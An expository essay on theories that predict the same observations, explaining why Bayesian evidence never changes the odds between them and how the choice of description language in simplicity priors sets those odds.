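# Theories that predict the same observations, and how the description language ranks them

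## What it means for theories to predict the same observations

Two theories can agree on every possible observation and still describe different worlds. The standard example comes from Isaac Newton's mechanics. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background in which every body is either moving or at rest, and he took the universe as a whole to be at rest in it. But as he realised, his laws predict the same observations if the whole universe is drifting through absolute space at a steady 300 kilometres per second. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the example famous in *The Scientific Image* (1980). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells his argument that nobody inside the universe can detect a constant motion of the whole, so no possible evidence favours rest over drift, or one speed over another.

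This holds only for velocity. Acceleration is measurable in Newton's mechanics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Absolute and Relational Space and Motion* describes one of Newton's examples. Two globes are joined by a cord, too far from anything else for an observer to see relative motion. The tension in the cord still shows how fast they rotate, but moving the whole system at a constant velocity adds no tension.

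No data can distinguish a universe at rest from one drifting at a constant velocity. Yet on many accounts of rational belief, a reasoner should trust simpler theories more, and "everything is at rest" is shorter to state than a speed and a direction. A reasoner who follows such an account therefore forms an opinion about absolute velocity that no measurement supports or could correct.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

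A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to each theory and revises it as data come in. A theory's *prior* is its probability before the reasoner takes the data into account. Its *likelihood* is the probability it gives to the observed data. The reasoner multiplies the two for each theory, then rescales the products to add up to one. Each rescaled product is that theory's *posterior*, its probability after the data.

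Suppose a device prints a 0 or a 1 every minute. One theory is that it picks each digit at random with equal chances, and another is that it always prints 1. A reasoner assigns these theories priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and then the device prints 1, 1, 1. The likelihood of that run is 1/8 under the random theory and 1 under the constant theory. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1125 and 0.1, which rescale to posteriors of about 0.53 and 0.47.

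The same calculation is quicker in odds. The reasoner starts at 9 to 1, multiplies by the ratio of the likelihoods, 1/8, and gets 9 to 8. Observing a fourth 1 would make the odds 9 to 16. Data change the odds only through that ratio, so if two theories always give the data equal likelihoods, their odds stay the same.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

The starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example were arbitrary. This is acceptable on what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the "Bayesian establishment view", which holds that rationality requires coherent probabilities and proper updating but doesn't constrain the starting point. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed instead to derive the prior from the length of the theory.

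The *description length* of a theory is the number of bits (zeros and ones) that it takes to write the theory down in a given *description language*, meaning a code or a programming language. A *simplicity prior* gives a theory of description length L a weight proportional to

2^(−L)

A theory whose description is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), which is the probability of producing that description by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a theory that is ten bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times the weight.

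In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) adopt this kind of prior for an AI system that would explain the world without acting in it. Their prior falls exponentially with the number of bits a theory needs "in some chosen language", and they conclude that the shorter of two theories with equal likelihood is exponentially more probable. They call the choice of language an important question but do not settle it.

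Newton's universe illustrates how such a prior treats theories that no data can separate. Every version of the theory uses the same number of bits to describe the laws of mechanics. One more bit specifies whether the universe is at rest or drifting, and if it is drifting, sixty further bits specify its velocity, twenty for each dimension of space. Rest therefore gets 2^60 (about a billion billion) times the weight of any particular drift velocity. But the code can describe 2^60 different drift velocities, and their combined weight equals the weight of rest. The reasoner is therefore almost certain that any given drift velocity is wrong, but gives even odds on whether the universe is drifting at all.

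Those even odds come from the marker bit. If drift has a one-bit marker and rest has a ten-bit marker, drift is favoured 512 to 1, though every prediction stays the same. Sterkenburg points out more generally that description lengths correspond to probability distributions, so a theory is simple relative to a way of measuring length, just as it is probable relative to a distribution.

### Agreement so far, agreement in passive data, agreement in everything

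When people say two theories "predict the same thing," they may mean any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

In the weakest sense, theories predict the same observations if they agree on the data collected so far. Such agreement is common and usually temporary. For a long time, physicists could explain the known behaviour of light either as a stream of particles or as waves in a medium. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the two speeds and found that light is faster in air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a case "transient" if only the evidence at hand fails to decide between the theories, and "permanent" if all possible evidence would fail.

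The physicist Pierre Duhem objected that Foucault's result refuted only the whole group of assumptions from which physicists had derived the particle theory's prediction, and that with enough effort they could have rebuilt an optics of particles to fit the result. Laws rarely fix the probability of an observation without further assumptions about instruments and surroundings, so a comparison of what two theories predict has to take each theory's laws and assumptions together. For example, Newton's two universes stop agreeing if we add to both the assumption that light travels at a fixed speed through absolute space, because a drifting laboratory would measure different speeds of light in different directions.

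A stronger claim is that the theories agree on all the data that anyone could collect passively, by watching without interfering, for however long. Causal models are the best illustration. Let X stand for whether a child plays violent video games and Y for whether the child is aggressive in the playground. Among 100 children, 30 play and are aggressive, 20 play and are not, 10 are aggressive without playing, and 40 do neither. (The figures are invented.)

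In one model, playing the games (X) causes aggression (Y). Half the children play, and players become aggressive with probability 0.6, the others with probability 0.2. In the reverse model, Y causes X. 40 percent of children are aggressive, and aggressive children take up the games with probability 3/4, the others with probability 1/3. Both models give the same probabilities for the four combinations of playing and aggression, so observing a million more children in the same way would not help distinguish them.

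Theories that predict the same observations can still predict different results when somebody intervenes. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where one *sees* x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y after one *makes* x happen.

| Share of children who are aggressive | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Among children seen to play | 60% | 60% |
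| Among children seen not to play | 20% | 20% |
| After an experimenter gives every child the games | 60% | 40% |
| After an experimenter takes the games from every child | 20% | 40% |

If an experimenter takes the games away from 20 children and 4 of them are aggressive, that result is about six times as likely under "X causes Y" as under "Y causes X". With the same proportion among 100 children, the factor is roughly 9,400, enough to outweigh most priors. But a model in which bullying causes both the gaming and the aggression can fit the same four numbers, and it makes the same 40 percent predictions as "Y causes X". Separating those two would take a different experiment, one that intervenes on the aggression.

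*Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) proves that for any two variables with finitely many values, a causal model in either direction can reproduce any pattern of correlation between them. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) works through a continuous case. Let X follow a bell curve with variance 1, and let Y equal X plus independent bell-curve noise of variance 1. The paper's formulas then give a reversed model with the same joint distribution, in which X equals half of Y plus independent noise of variance 1/2. If Y is forced to some value, X is unaffected in the original model but shifts with Y in the reversed one.

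More data of the same kind do not help to choose between theories that predict the same observations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for learners that see only passive data. In the worst case, such a learner's expected error about interventions is at least half of the largest disagreement between any two models that still fit the data. Where the disagreement concerns situations that passive data never contain, this minimum does not shrink as the sample grows. The paper also describes image classifiers trained on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink varied with the digit's size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the experimenters edited one digit at a time, the classifiers' answers did not match the labels given by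 the digits' shapes on 26 percent of the edits.

Here researchers can check whether a preference for simplicity leads to the right answer. Mooij and colleagues tested methods that guess the causal direction from passive data by choosing the direction that gives the less complicated model, a principle they describe as a special case of Occam's razor. They used 100 pairs of variables, such as the altitude and mean temperature of weather stations, whose true causal direction they had decided from outside knowledge. One of the best methods was right 63 percent of the time, give or take 10 points. This is a modest success, and they say that statistical significance would require more pairs. Nobody could assemble such a test set for the resting and drifting universes, because there is no outside knowledge of the true answers.

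The strongest claim is that the theories agree on all possible data, the results of every possible experiment included. Theories that agree to this extent are *observationally equivalent*. In symbols, T₁ and T₂ are observationally equivalent if, for every plan of experiments e and every sequence of observations o,

P(o | T₁, e) = P(o | T₂, e)

The idea is older than the probabilistic wording. *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020) traces one version to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who called two theories empirically equivalent if they imply the same observational sentences for all possible observations, past, present and future, including those at places and times that nobody can reach. Two theories that differ only about what an observer in an unreachable galaxy would see are therefore not equivalent, even though nobody on Earth will ever tell them apart. The same is true of theories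 that differ only about the results of experiments that are too expensive or too cruel to run.

The definition above is stricter than the usual one in causal inference, where "observationally equivalent" usually means agreement on passive data alone. Khanzadeh and colleagues and Mooij and colleagues both use the term in that weaker sense. The two video-game models are observationally equivalent in the weaker sense but not by the definition above, because they predict different results when the games are taken away. Newton's two universes do meet the definition above, and together with all the other drifts they form an *equivalence class*, a set of theories that are all observationally equivalent to one another.

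Different causal models can also predict the same observations. Pearl's scheme, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises, has a level above seeing and doing, called imagining, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. Suppose half of all patients recover from a disease, with or without a certain drug. In one model, the drug has no effect on anyone. In another, it saves the half who would die without it and kills the half who would live without it. Both models predict 50 percent recovery in each arm of every trial. If no test reveals which half a patient belongs to, and each patient has the disease only once, no experiment can distinguish the models. Yet they disagree about every patient who took the drug and recovered. The first model implies that the patient would have recovered without the drug, and the second implies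 that the patient would have died.

Some AI designers face the question because they want systems that report posterior probabilities for statements nobody can check. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over true-or-false statements about the world, including *latent* statements, whose truth nobody observes directly. If a user asked such a system whether the drug had saved a particular patient, it would return a probability. The part of that probability that depends on the choice between the two drug models would come from the prior.

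## Why evidence never changes the odds between equivalent theories

The two drug models give the same probability to every possible trial result, so no trial can change the odds between them. The proof takes a few lines. Let A1 and A2 be observationally equivalent theories, and suppose a reasoner follows a plan of experiments e and observes o₁, o₂ and so on up to oₙ. Bayes' rule in odds form gives

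P(A1 | o₁…oₙ, e) / P(A2 | o₁…oₙ, e) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × P(A1) / P(A2)

Each factor rₖ is the likelihood ratio for one observation. It is the probability of oₖ under A1, given the earlier observations, divided by the same probability under A2. A1's conditional probability for oₖ is its probability for the first k observations divided by its probability for the first k − 1. Equivalent theories agree on the probability of every sequence, so A2 gives the same two numbers and rₖ equals 1. The product of these factors is therefore also 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds after any amount of data.

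Data change the odds only through likelihood ratios, so any subjectivity left in the odds comes from the priors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes.

The derivation requires both priors to be above zero, since otherwise there are no meaningful odds. It also requires the theories to assign the same probability to the reasoner running the experiments. If A1 made a laboratory more likely to win funding for a telescope, the telescope's existence would be evidence for A1. The encyclopedia addresses this by counting such facts among the outcomes, and fully equivalent theories give those the same probabilities too.

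Finally, the reasoner must change its probabilities only in response to data. But according to the encyclopedia, scientists can also reassess how plausible a theory is when they meet a new argument, a change it classes as non-Bayesian. So the odds between equivalent theories can change in practice, but only through argument.

### What data move and what they leave alone

Suppose A1 and A2 are equivalent and a third theory, B, makes different predictions. A reasoner starts with probabilities of 0.4 for A1, 0.1 for A2 and 0.5 for B. Then data arrive that are 100 times as probable under A1 as under B. Since A2 makes the same predictions as A1, the same ratio holds for A2. Multiplying priors by relative likelihoods gives 40, 10 and 0.5, which rescale to about 0.792, 0.198 and 0.010. B is now very improbable, but A1 is still four times as probable as A2.

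It helps to write the posterior of A1 as a product:

P(A1 | data) = P(A1 or A2 | data) × P(A1 | A1 or A2)

The first factor is the weight of the whole equivalence class, which the data raised from 0.5 to 0.99. The second is A1's share of the class, which stayed at 0.8. The *within-class odds* are the ratio of two theories' shares, here 4 to 1.

Now add a statement X that is true if A1 or B is true, and false if A2 is true.

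| | Before the data | Data favour the A class 100 to 1 | Data favour the A class 10,000 to 1 | Data favour B 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4 | 0.792 | 0.7999 | 0.008 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.2000 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.990 |
| Odds of A1 to A2 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| X | 0.9 | 0.802 | 0.8000 | 0.998 |

The probability of X falls from 0.9 to 0.802 as the data come in. This is partly an ordinary response to evidence, since the data count against B, one of the two ways for X to be true. But as the probability of the A class approaches 1, the probability of X approaches 0.8, whether A1 or A2 is true. If A2 is true, the reasoner remains 80 percent confident in X forever, even though X is false.

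The same holds for any statement X and any number of classes. The posterior of X is the average of its probabilities within each class, weighted by the classes' posteriors. Data change the weights, but the probability of X within each class stays at its prior value. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, derive the general version and work through a case with three hypotheses, two of them equivalent. Each of the two gets a fixed share of the pair's posterior. They conclude that the separate posteriors aren't worth calculating and that one should merge the pair into a single hypothesis.

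A bad split of prior weight within a class also never causes bad forecasts, so a reasoner can't detect it from its own mistakes. Sterkenburg describes predictors that average the forecasts of many theories, weighting each by its prior and by how well it has predicted so far. One can score a forecaster by its *log loss*, which grows by −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which the forecaster gave probability p. Sterkenburg proves that the averaging predictor's total loss exceeds that of any theory in the pool by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is that theory's prior weight. Since A1 and A2 make the same forecasts, their weights add up in this calculation. Their combined weight is 0.5, so the averaging predictor loses at most one bit more in total than A1 or A2 would. That bound is the same whether the split is 0.4 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.4999 and 0.0001.

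### Theories that are almost equivalent

If two theories differ at all in their predictions, enough data will overcome any prior odds between them. The amount needed depends on how far the predictions differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy measures this difference by the expected value of log₂ of the likelihood ratio for an observation, assuming that one of the theories is true. This number, d, is never negative, and for a given experiment it is zero only if the two theories give each outcome the same probability.

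Both d and description length are measured in bits, so they are easy to compare. If the true theory's description is 20 bits longer than its rival's, the prior odds against it are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. Each observation shifts the odds toward the true theory by d bits on average, so the odds are even after about 20/d observations.

| True theory and rival | Bits per observation (d) | Observations needed to close a 20-bit gap |
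|---|---|---|
| A coin that always lands heads; rival: a fair coin | 1 | 20 |
| Video games cause aggression; rival: the reverse; an experimenter takes away the games | 0.13 | about 150 |
| A fair coin; rival: a coin that lands heads 51.9% of the time | 0.001 | about 20,000 |
| Video games cause aggression; rival: the reverse; an observer only watches | 0 | never |
| Two observationally equivalent theories, in any experiment | 0 | never |

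These figures are averages. With the two coins in the third row, 20,000 tosses yield 20 bits of evidence, give or take about 8, so the true theory will still be well behind in some runs. The encyclopedia proves that if observations are independent and each carries some minimum of information, however small, a long enough series will almost surely drive the likelihood ratio of the false theory to the true one as close to zero as one likes.

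"Long enough" can be very long. When d is one trillionth of a bit, a reasoner who makes one observation per second needs more than 600,000 years to close the gap. For anyone with a limited lifetime, such theories are equivalent in practice. But d depends on the experiment as well as the pair of theories, so a better experiment can raise it. Foucault raised it by comparing the speed of light in air and in water, and the experimenter in the table raises it by no longer watching and by taking the games away. For observationally equivalent theories, d is zero in every experiment, so no better experiment exists.

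### Why convergence theorems do not help

Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that people who start with different priors will come to agree if they see enough of the same data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states and proves it. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two people give to infinite sequences of observations, and suppose that P gives positive probability to every event that Q does. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the two people's forecasts merge as the data accumulate, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the whole remaining future shrinks to zero.

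QuantEcon simulates two people who watch the same coin, which lands heads 65 percent of the time. At first, one expects heads with probability 0.11 and the other with probability 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart, and the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event in the future tosses has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. (Strictly speaking, convergence for a coin with one fixed bias follows from a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.) The condition on P and Q matters because two people who are each certain of a different bias never get any closer.

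The theorem covers differences in forecasts, so it does not settle disagreements about X. Suppose the reasoner from the earlier example has a colleague whose priors for A1 and A2 are swapped: 0.1 for A1, 0.4 for A2 and 0.5 for B. Both put half the weight on the A class and half on B, so they will always make the same forecasts, but they will never agree on the probability of X. The reasoner starts at 0.9 and the colleague at 0.6, and data that favour the A class drive them further apart, towards 0.8 and 0.2.

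P and Q are probabilities over sequences of observations, so the theorem covers only events that the observations would eventually settle. QuantEcon's proof uses this fact at a key step. That step fails if we add the event "A1 is true" to the space of possibilities, because no sequence of observations settles whether A1 is true.

Sterkenburg uses the same theorem to show that an averaging predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever the true theory is in the pool. The result does not determine how the predictor divides its weight among theories that all make those forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the true hypothesis has equivalent rivals, the evidence can push only the claim that one of these hypotheses is true towards probability 1. Any further preference among them has to come from the priors.

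### Non-identified parameters

Statisticians have long known this problem as *non-identification*. A statistical model contains parameters, which are unknown numbers such as the bias of a coin. A parameter is non-identified if two of its values can give the same probability to every possible data set. In *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, Florens and Simoni (2021) group parameter values that match in this way into equivalence classes, and they call a quantity identified if it is constant within each class. In the example above, the truth of B is identified but the truth of X is not.

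San Martín and González give a medical example. Researchers want to know what share of a population has a disease, but they have only one test, of unknown accuracy, and nothing better to check it against. Suppose, using invented figures, that 26 percent of people test positive. It could be that 20 percent are ill and the test is right 90 percent of the time, for ill and healthy people alike, which gives 18 percent true positives and 8 percent false positives. Or it could be that 10 percent are ill and the test is right 80 percent of the time, which gives 8 percent true positives and 18 percent false ones. Testing more people won't separate these possibilities. If the prior odds are 3 to 1 in favor of the first and the data rule out everything else, the expected share of ill people is 17.5 percent after a thousand tests or a million, whereas prior odds of 1 to 3 make it 12.5 percent.

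Here a better test would distinguish the two possibilities, so they are equivalent only with respect to one kind of data. The arithmetic is the same as for theories that no experiment can separate, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on why the likelihoods are equal.

In 1971 the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley remarked that unidentifiability causes "no real difficulty" in the Bayesian approach. In classical statistics, a non-identified parameter has no consistent estimate, meaning one that approaches the true value as the sample grows. A Bayesian who starts with a prior over all the parameters always gets a posterior over all of them. Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts* quotes more of the passage, in which Lindley is more careful. He explains that if a parameter does not appear in the likelihood, its distribution given the other parameters is the same before and after the data. Its overall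 distribution may still shift, because the data change beliefs about the other parameters. When the prior links them strongly, data that do not involve the parameter directly can be very informative about it. X behaves this way in the example.

Another statistician, Joseph Kadane, observed in the 1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. A prior yields an answer without making the parameter identified. One exception is a prior that rules possibilities out. San Martín and González consider data that depend only on the size of a number and not on its sign. If the prior gives negative numbers zero probability, the data do determine the number, but only because the statistician excluded half the candidates beforehand. Florens and Simoni describe less artificial models in which the prior identifies a parameter that would otherwise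 be unidentified. In these models, the prior allows only one value of the hidden parameter for each value of the identified one. The fixed-odds result still holds, because the odds within each class were already infinite before any data arrived.

San Martín and González reject Lindley's relaxed view. They argue that a posterior for a non-identified parameter reflects only learning about the identified parameter, and they want statisticians to warn readers of this, since the results are otherwise "illusory solutions". The warning is sound, but they go too far in claiming that such a posterior provides no information about the non-identified parameter. If only 1 percent of people test positive, and the test catches at least half of all cases, then at most 2 percent of people are ill. We have therefore learned something about the share of ill people, even though it is non-identified. Both sides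 accept the same mathematics. The practical danger is that readers cannot tell from the number alone whether a posterior of 0.802 is for X or for something that evidence could settle.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, writes that there is no "Bayesian free lunch". The analysis always goes through if the prior is proper, meaning that its total weight is finite, but some quantities will have a posterior identical to their prior. For example, suppose a reasoner considers only laws that make absolute velocity undetectable, and under every such set of laws gives even odds to Newton's universe being at rest or drifting. The probability of drift then stays at one half whatever the data.

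Improper priors, whose total weight is infinite, cause worse trouble. Statisticians often use them to express ignorance, for instance by spreading weight evenly over every possible length of an object. Measurements usually make very large lengths so improbable that the total becomes finite. But suppose someone spreads weight evenly over every velocity at which Newton's universe might drift, with no upper limit. Every velocity gives the data the same likelihood, so the weights stay flat and their total stays infinite. The reasoner then has no posterior for velocity. A Bayesian therefore cannot express ignorance this way within an equivalence class, and has to get definite odds from somewhere else, such as the lengths of the theories' descriptions.

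## How the description language sets those odds

Description lengths give definite odds only after someone has chosen a language. A theory that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another, because languages differ in what they have built in. When theories predict the same observations, a change of language can turn odds of a million to one for a theory into far longer odds against it. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a limit to how much a theory's length can differ between two languages. People who use simplicity priors often cite that limit as a reason not to worry about the choice of language, but it is a good reason only when the theories make different predictions.

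### Universal machines and the invariance theorem

A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program, given a suitable translation. The machine determines what each string of bits means, so choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a description language.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, builds a universal machine from Turing machines, idealised computers that each follow one fixed table of rules. He numbers all the Turing machines. The universal machine first reads a prefix that gives the number of one of them, then runs that machine on the bits that follow. The prefix also has to show where it ends, so it consists of a 0 for each bit of the number, then a 1, then the number itself. A machine with a ten-bit number therefore has a 21-bit prefix.

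No program may be the beginning of another, so the machine can always detect when it has read a complete one. A program's weight is the probability of producing it with tosses of a fair coin. Under this rule, no sequence of tosses can start with two different programs, so the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, a result known as *Kraft's inequality*.

Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that make two universal machines print x. Here x is a complete statement of a theory, including its claims about things nobody observes. (If a program only had to print the probabilities of observations, equivalent theories would share all their programs.) The *invariance theorem* states that there is a number c such that, for every x,

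−c ≤ K₁(x) − K₂(x) ≤ c

To prove it, we start with the shortest program for x on the second machine and add a prefix that makes the first machine simulate the second. The combined program makes the first machine print x, and it is longer only by the length of the prefix. The same argument works in the other direction, so c, the *translation constant*, is the length of the longer prefix. It depends on the two machines but not on x.

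The theorem covers only universal machines that can simulate any other machine by adding a prefix to that machine's programs. Some universal machines can't do this. For example, a machine that accepts a program only if every bit appears twice can still compute anything computable, but all its descriptions are twice as long, and no constant bounds the extra length.

In practice, the translation constant is about the length of an interpreter, a program written in one language that runs programs written in another. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that "reasonable" choices of machine would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Two hundred bits is about 25 characters of text, which hardly matters when compressing a library, but a 200-bit difference changes the odds between two theories by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60.

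### Why the constant matters less as data accumulate

In bits, the posterior odds between two theories A and B are a sum:

log₂(odds of A to B) = (length of B − length of A) + log₂ r₁ + log₂ r₂ + … + log₂ rₙ

The bracket is the contribution of the simplicity prior, and each r is the likelihood ratio for one observation. Changing the machine can shift each length by up to c, and therefore the bracket by up to 2c, which is 400 bits if c is 200 bits. But if the theories make different predictions, the sum of the other terms keeps growing with more observations. In the experiment where the experimenter takes away the video games, each child adds about 0.13 bits on average in favor of the true theory, so about 3,000 children make up for a shift of 400 bits.

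If A and B are observationally equivalent, every r equals 1, so every logarithm is zero and only the bracket remains. Shifting the bracket by 400 bits changes the odds by a factor of 2^400, however many observations there are.

Sterkenburg points out that the theorem is reassuring only if one chooses the machines before the data. Suppose one chooses two machines with a translation constant of 200 bits and then lets a sequence of digits grow. The gap between the two description lengths is at most 0.2 bits per digit after a thousand digits and 0.0002 after a million, so the choice of machine matters less and less. But if one starts with a particular sequence and then chooses the machines, the gap can be "literally anything". For example, the shortest description of a million coin tosses on an ordinary machine is almost certainly about a million bits long, but one can build another machine that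 prints those tosses when it reads a single 0. The theorem still holds, because the translation constant between these two machines is about a million bits.

Anyone comparing two given theories has already fixed what the descriptions must describe and can choose only the machine. In *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, Scorzato (2012) says that shortest-program length is suited to studying theories that describe more and more data in a fixed language. He denies that it can compare theories on fixed data when each is written in its own preferred language, because any theory is trivially short in some language.

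Even when theories make different predictions, the choice of universal machine can have a lasting effect. The invariance theorem keeps the total losses of any two universal machines' predictors within a fixed number of bits of each other, but Sterkenburg (2018) proves in *Universal Prediction* that for every universal machine there are a second machine and an infinite sequence on which the two predictors never come to agree. Such sequences are exceptional, since every computable theory gives them probability zero.

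### Aaronson's argument that language is a lower-order effect

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that vocabulary makes little difference to learning. His *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green before 1 January 2030, and blue afterwards". The first hypothesis looks simpler in English. But another language might have no words for green and blue, and instead have "grue", meaning green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen", meaning the reverse. In that language the second hypothesis is "all emeralds are grue", and the first needs a clause about dates.

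Aaronson replies by considering how the number of bits needed to state an arbitrary hypothesis grows with n, the size of the learning problem. People who speak of grue and bleen can define "green" once and reuse the definition, which adds a fixed number of bits to their descriptions. Such details have almost no effect on whether description lengths grow like n² or like 2^n. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which fades as problems become more complicated.

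A standard theorem that he uses relates the length of hypotheses to the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the learner considers every hypothesis of up to k bits and picks any one that fits all the examples so far. About 100 × (0.69k + 4.6) examples are enough for the learner to be 99 percent sure that this hypothesis is right about at least 99 percent of new examples from the same source. An awkward vocabulary that adds 100 bits to k raises this number by about 6,900, which is a 10 percent increase if k was 1,000 but only 0.1 percent if k was 100,000.

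Aaronson makes an exception for languages that differ in expressive power. Someone who has never heard of differential equations would need an enormous table of precomputed solutions to use Newton's mechanics, and might find it no simpler than the ancient astronomy of epicycles. Aaronson also concedes that vocabulary could matter to someone who wants to use simplicity to predict the colour of emeralds after 2030.

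Aaronson's argument works for the problem he poses, but it does not carry over to equivalent theories. Two given theories have fixed lengths, and there is no growing n to make the difference between them negligible. The theorem also guarantees only accurate predictions, which a learner gets equally from either theory. Aaronson himself observes that differences between hypotheses matter to a learner only insofar as they lead to different predictions, and learning theory relies on this when it deals with infinitely many hypotheses. It measures the size of such a pool by its *VC-dimension*, the largest number of examples for which the pool contains, for each possible pattern of answers, a hypothesis that matches it. Adding a thousand equivalent copies of every hypothesis would change neither the VC-dimension nor the number of examples needed. By contrast, anyone will be able to check the answer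 to the riddle about emeralds in January 2030.

### Reversing the odds

Let T1 and T2 be theories that predict the same observations. In a language L, the shortest description of T1 takes 100 bits and that of T2 takes 120. The simplicity prior then favours T1 by odds of 2^20 to 1, or about a million to 1.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a way to shorten any chosen description. A second machine behaves like the first, except that when it reads one particular very short program, it runs a long program of the first machine. Applying this to T2 gives a language L' in which "0" names T2 and every program of L gets a leading "1". T2 now takes 1 bit and T1 takes 101, so the odds are 2^100 to 1 in favour of T2, or about 10^30 to 1.

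L' meets all the formal requirements. It can express everything that L can. No program is the beginning of another, because "0" is the only program that starts with a 0, and none of the old programs was the beginning of another before each gained a leading 1. The odds between any two theories other than T2 stay the same, since both descriptions became one bit longer. The invariance theorem also holds. L' can simulate L with the one-bit prefix "1". L needs a prefix containing the 120-bit description of T2 and a few instructions to simulate L', so the translation constant is a little over 120 bits.

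The designer of the language can also set the odds to values in between, in steps of a factor of 2, by putting filler bits after the "0".

| How the language names T2 | Length of T1 | Length of T2 | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its 120-bit program in L | 100 | 120 | 2^20 to 1 for T1 |
| "0" and 110 filler bits | 101 | 111 | 2^10 to 1 for T1 |
| "0" and 100 filler bits | 101 | 101 | even |
| "0" alone (L') | 101 | 1 | 2^100 to 1 for T2 |

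L' is plainly artificial, which may be a reason to reject it. But someone who adopts L' will hardly ever notice any loss of predictive accuracy.

### What the reversal costs in predictions

Consider two people who predict by averaging the forecasts of all theories, one with weights from L and the other with weights from L'. Let P₁(x), P₂(x), P₃(x) and so on be the probabilities that the theories give to the data x, where the first two are T1 and T2, and let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the weights from L. Assume that these weights add up to 1. The person using L gives the data the probability

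M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

and has a total log loss of −log₂ M(x) bits. Now replace the weights with those from L', and call the new sum M'(x). Every theory except T2 has one more bit in its description and therefore half its old weight. T2 has more weight than before. Each term in M'(x) is thus at least half of the matching term in M(x), which gives

M'(x) ≥ ½ M(x), and so −log₂ M'(x) ≤ −log₂ M(x) + 1

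The new weights add up to slightly less than 1, and rescaling them can only raise M'(x). The person using L' therefore loses at most 1 bit more in total than the person using L. This is true of any data, whatever produced them and however long they are. Over a trillion observations, it comes to at most a trillionth of a bit per observation. (If the weights from L added up to only one half before rescaling, the bound would be about 1.6 bits.)

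The difference can be much larger in the other direction. L gives T1 and T2 a combined weight of only about 2^(−100), while L' gives them about one half. If their shared predictions are right, the person using L' can lose up to about 99 bits less than the person using L. A third language could use "0" to name T1 instead, which would make the odds 2^120 to 1 for T1. Its total loss would never differ from that of L' by more than 10^(−29) bits, so the success of L' doesn't count in favour of T2. The lower loss comes from the weight of the whole equivalence class, whichever theory has most of it.

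A simple exchange removes even that tiny difference. Take L and swap the two programs, so that the 100-bit program now names T2 and the 120-bit program names T1. The odds change from 2^20 to 1 for T1 to 2^20 to 1 for T2. The two theories give every x the same probability, so

M(x) = (w₁ + w₂)P₁(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

The weights of T1 and T2 enter this formula only through their sum, which the swap does not change. A forecast for the next observation is the value of M for the data with that observation added, divided by the value of M for the data so far. Every forecast therefore stays the same, as it does under any change to the two weights that keeps their sum fixed. Two people whose weights differ only in this way will make identical forecasts in every experiment, so predictive success cannot favour either weighting.

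Even when theories make different predictions, forecasts may not determine their weights. In the discussion below *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang (2025) gives an example with three theories, one of which is an even mixture of the other two. Suppose the first theory is that a device always prints 0, the second is that it always prints 1, and the third is that it tosses a fair coin once to choose which digit to print forever. Someone who gives each theory a third of the weight will always make the same forecasts as someone who gives the first two half each and ignores the third.

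### Choosing a machine is choosing the weights

Bédard proves the converse of Kraft's inequality, which is that for any list of lengths whose weights add up to at most 1, there is a code with exactly those lengths. To give three theories weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, one can name them "0", "10" and "11", and can then move the large weight to another theory by swapping the two theories' names.

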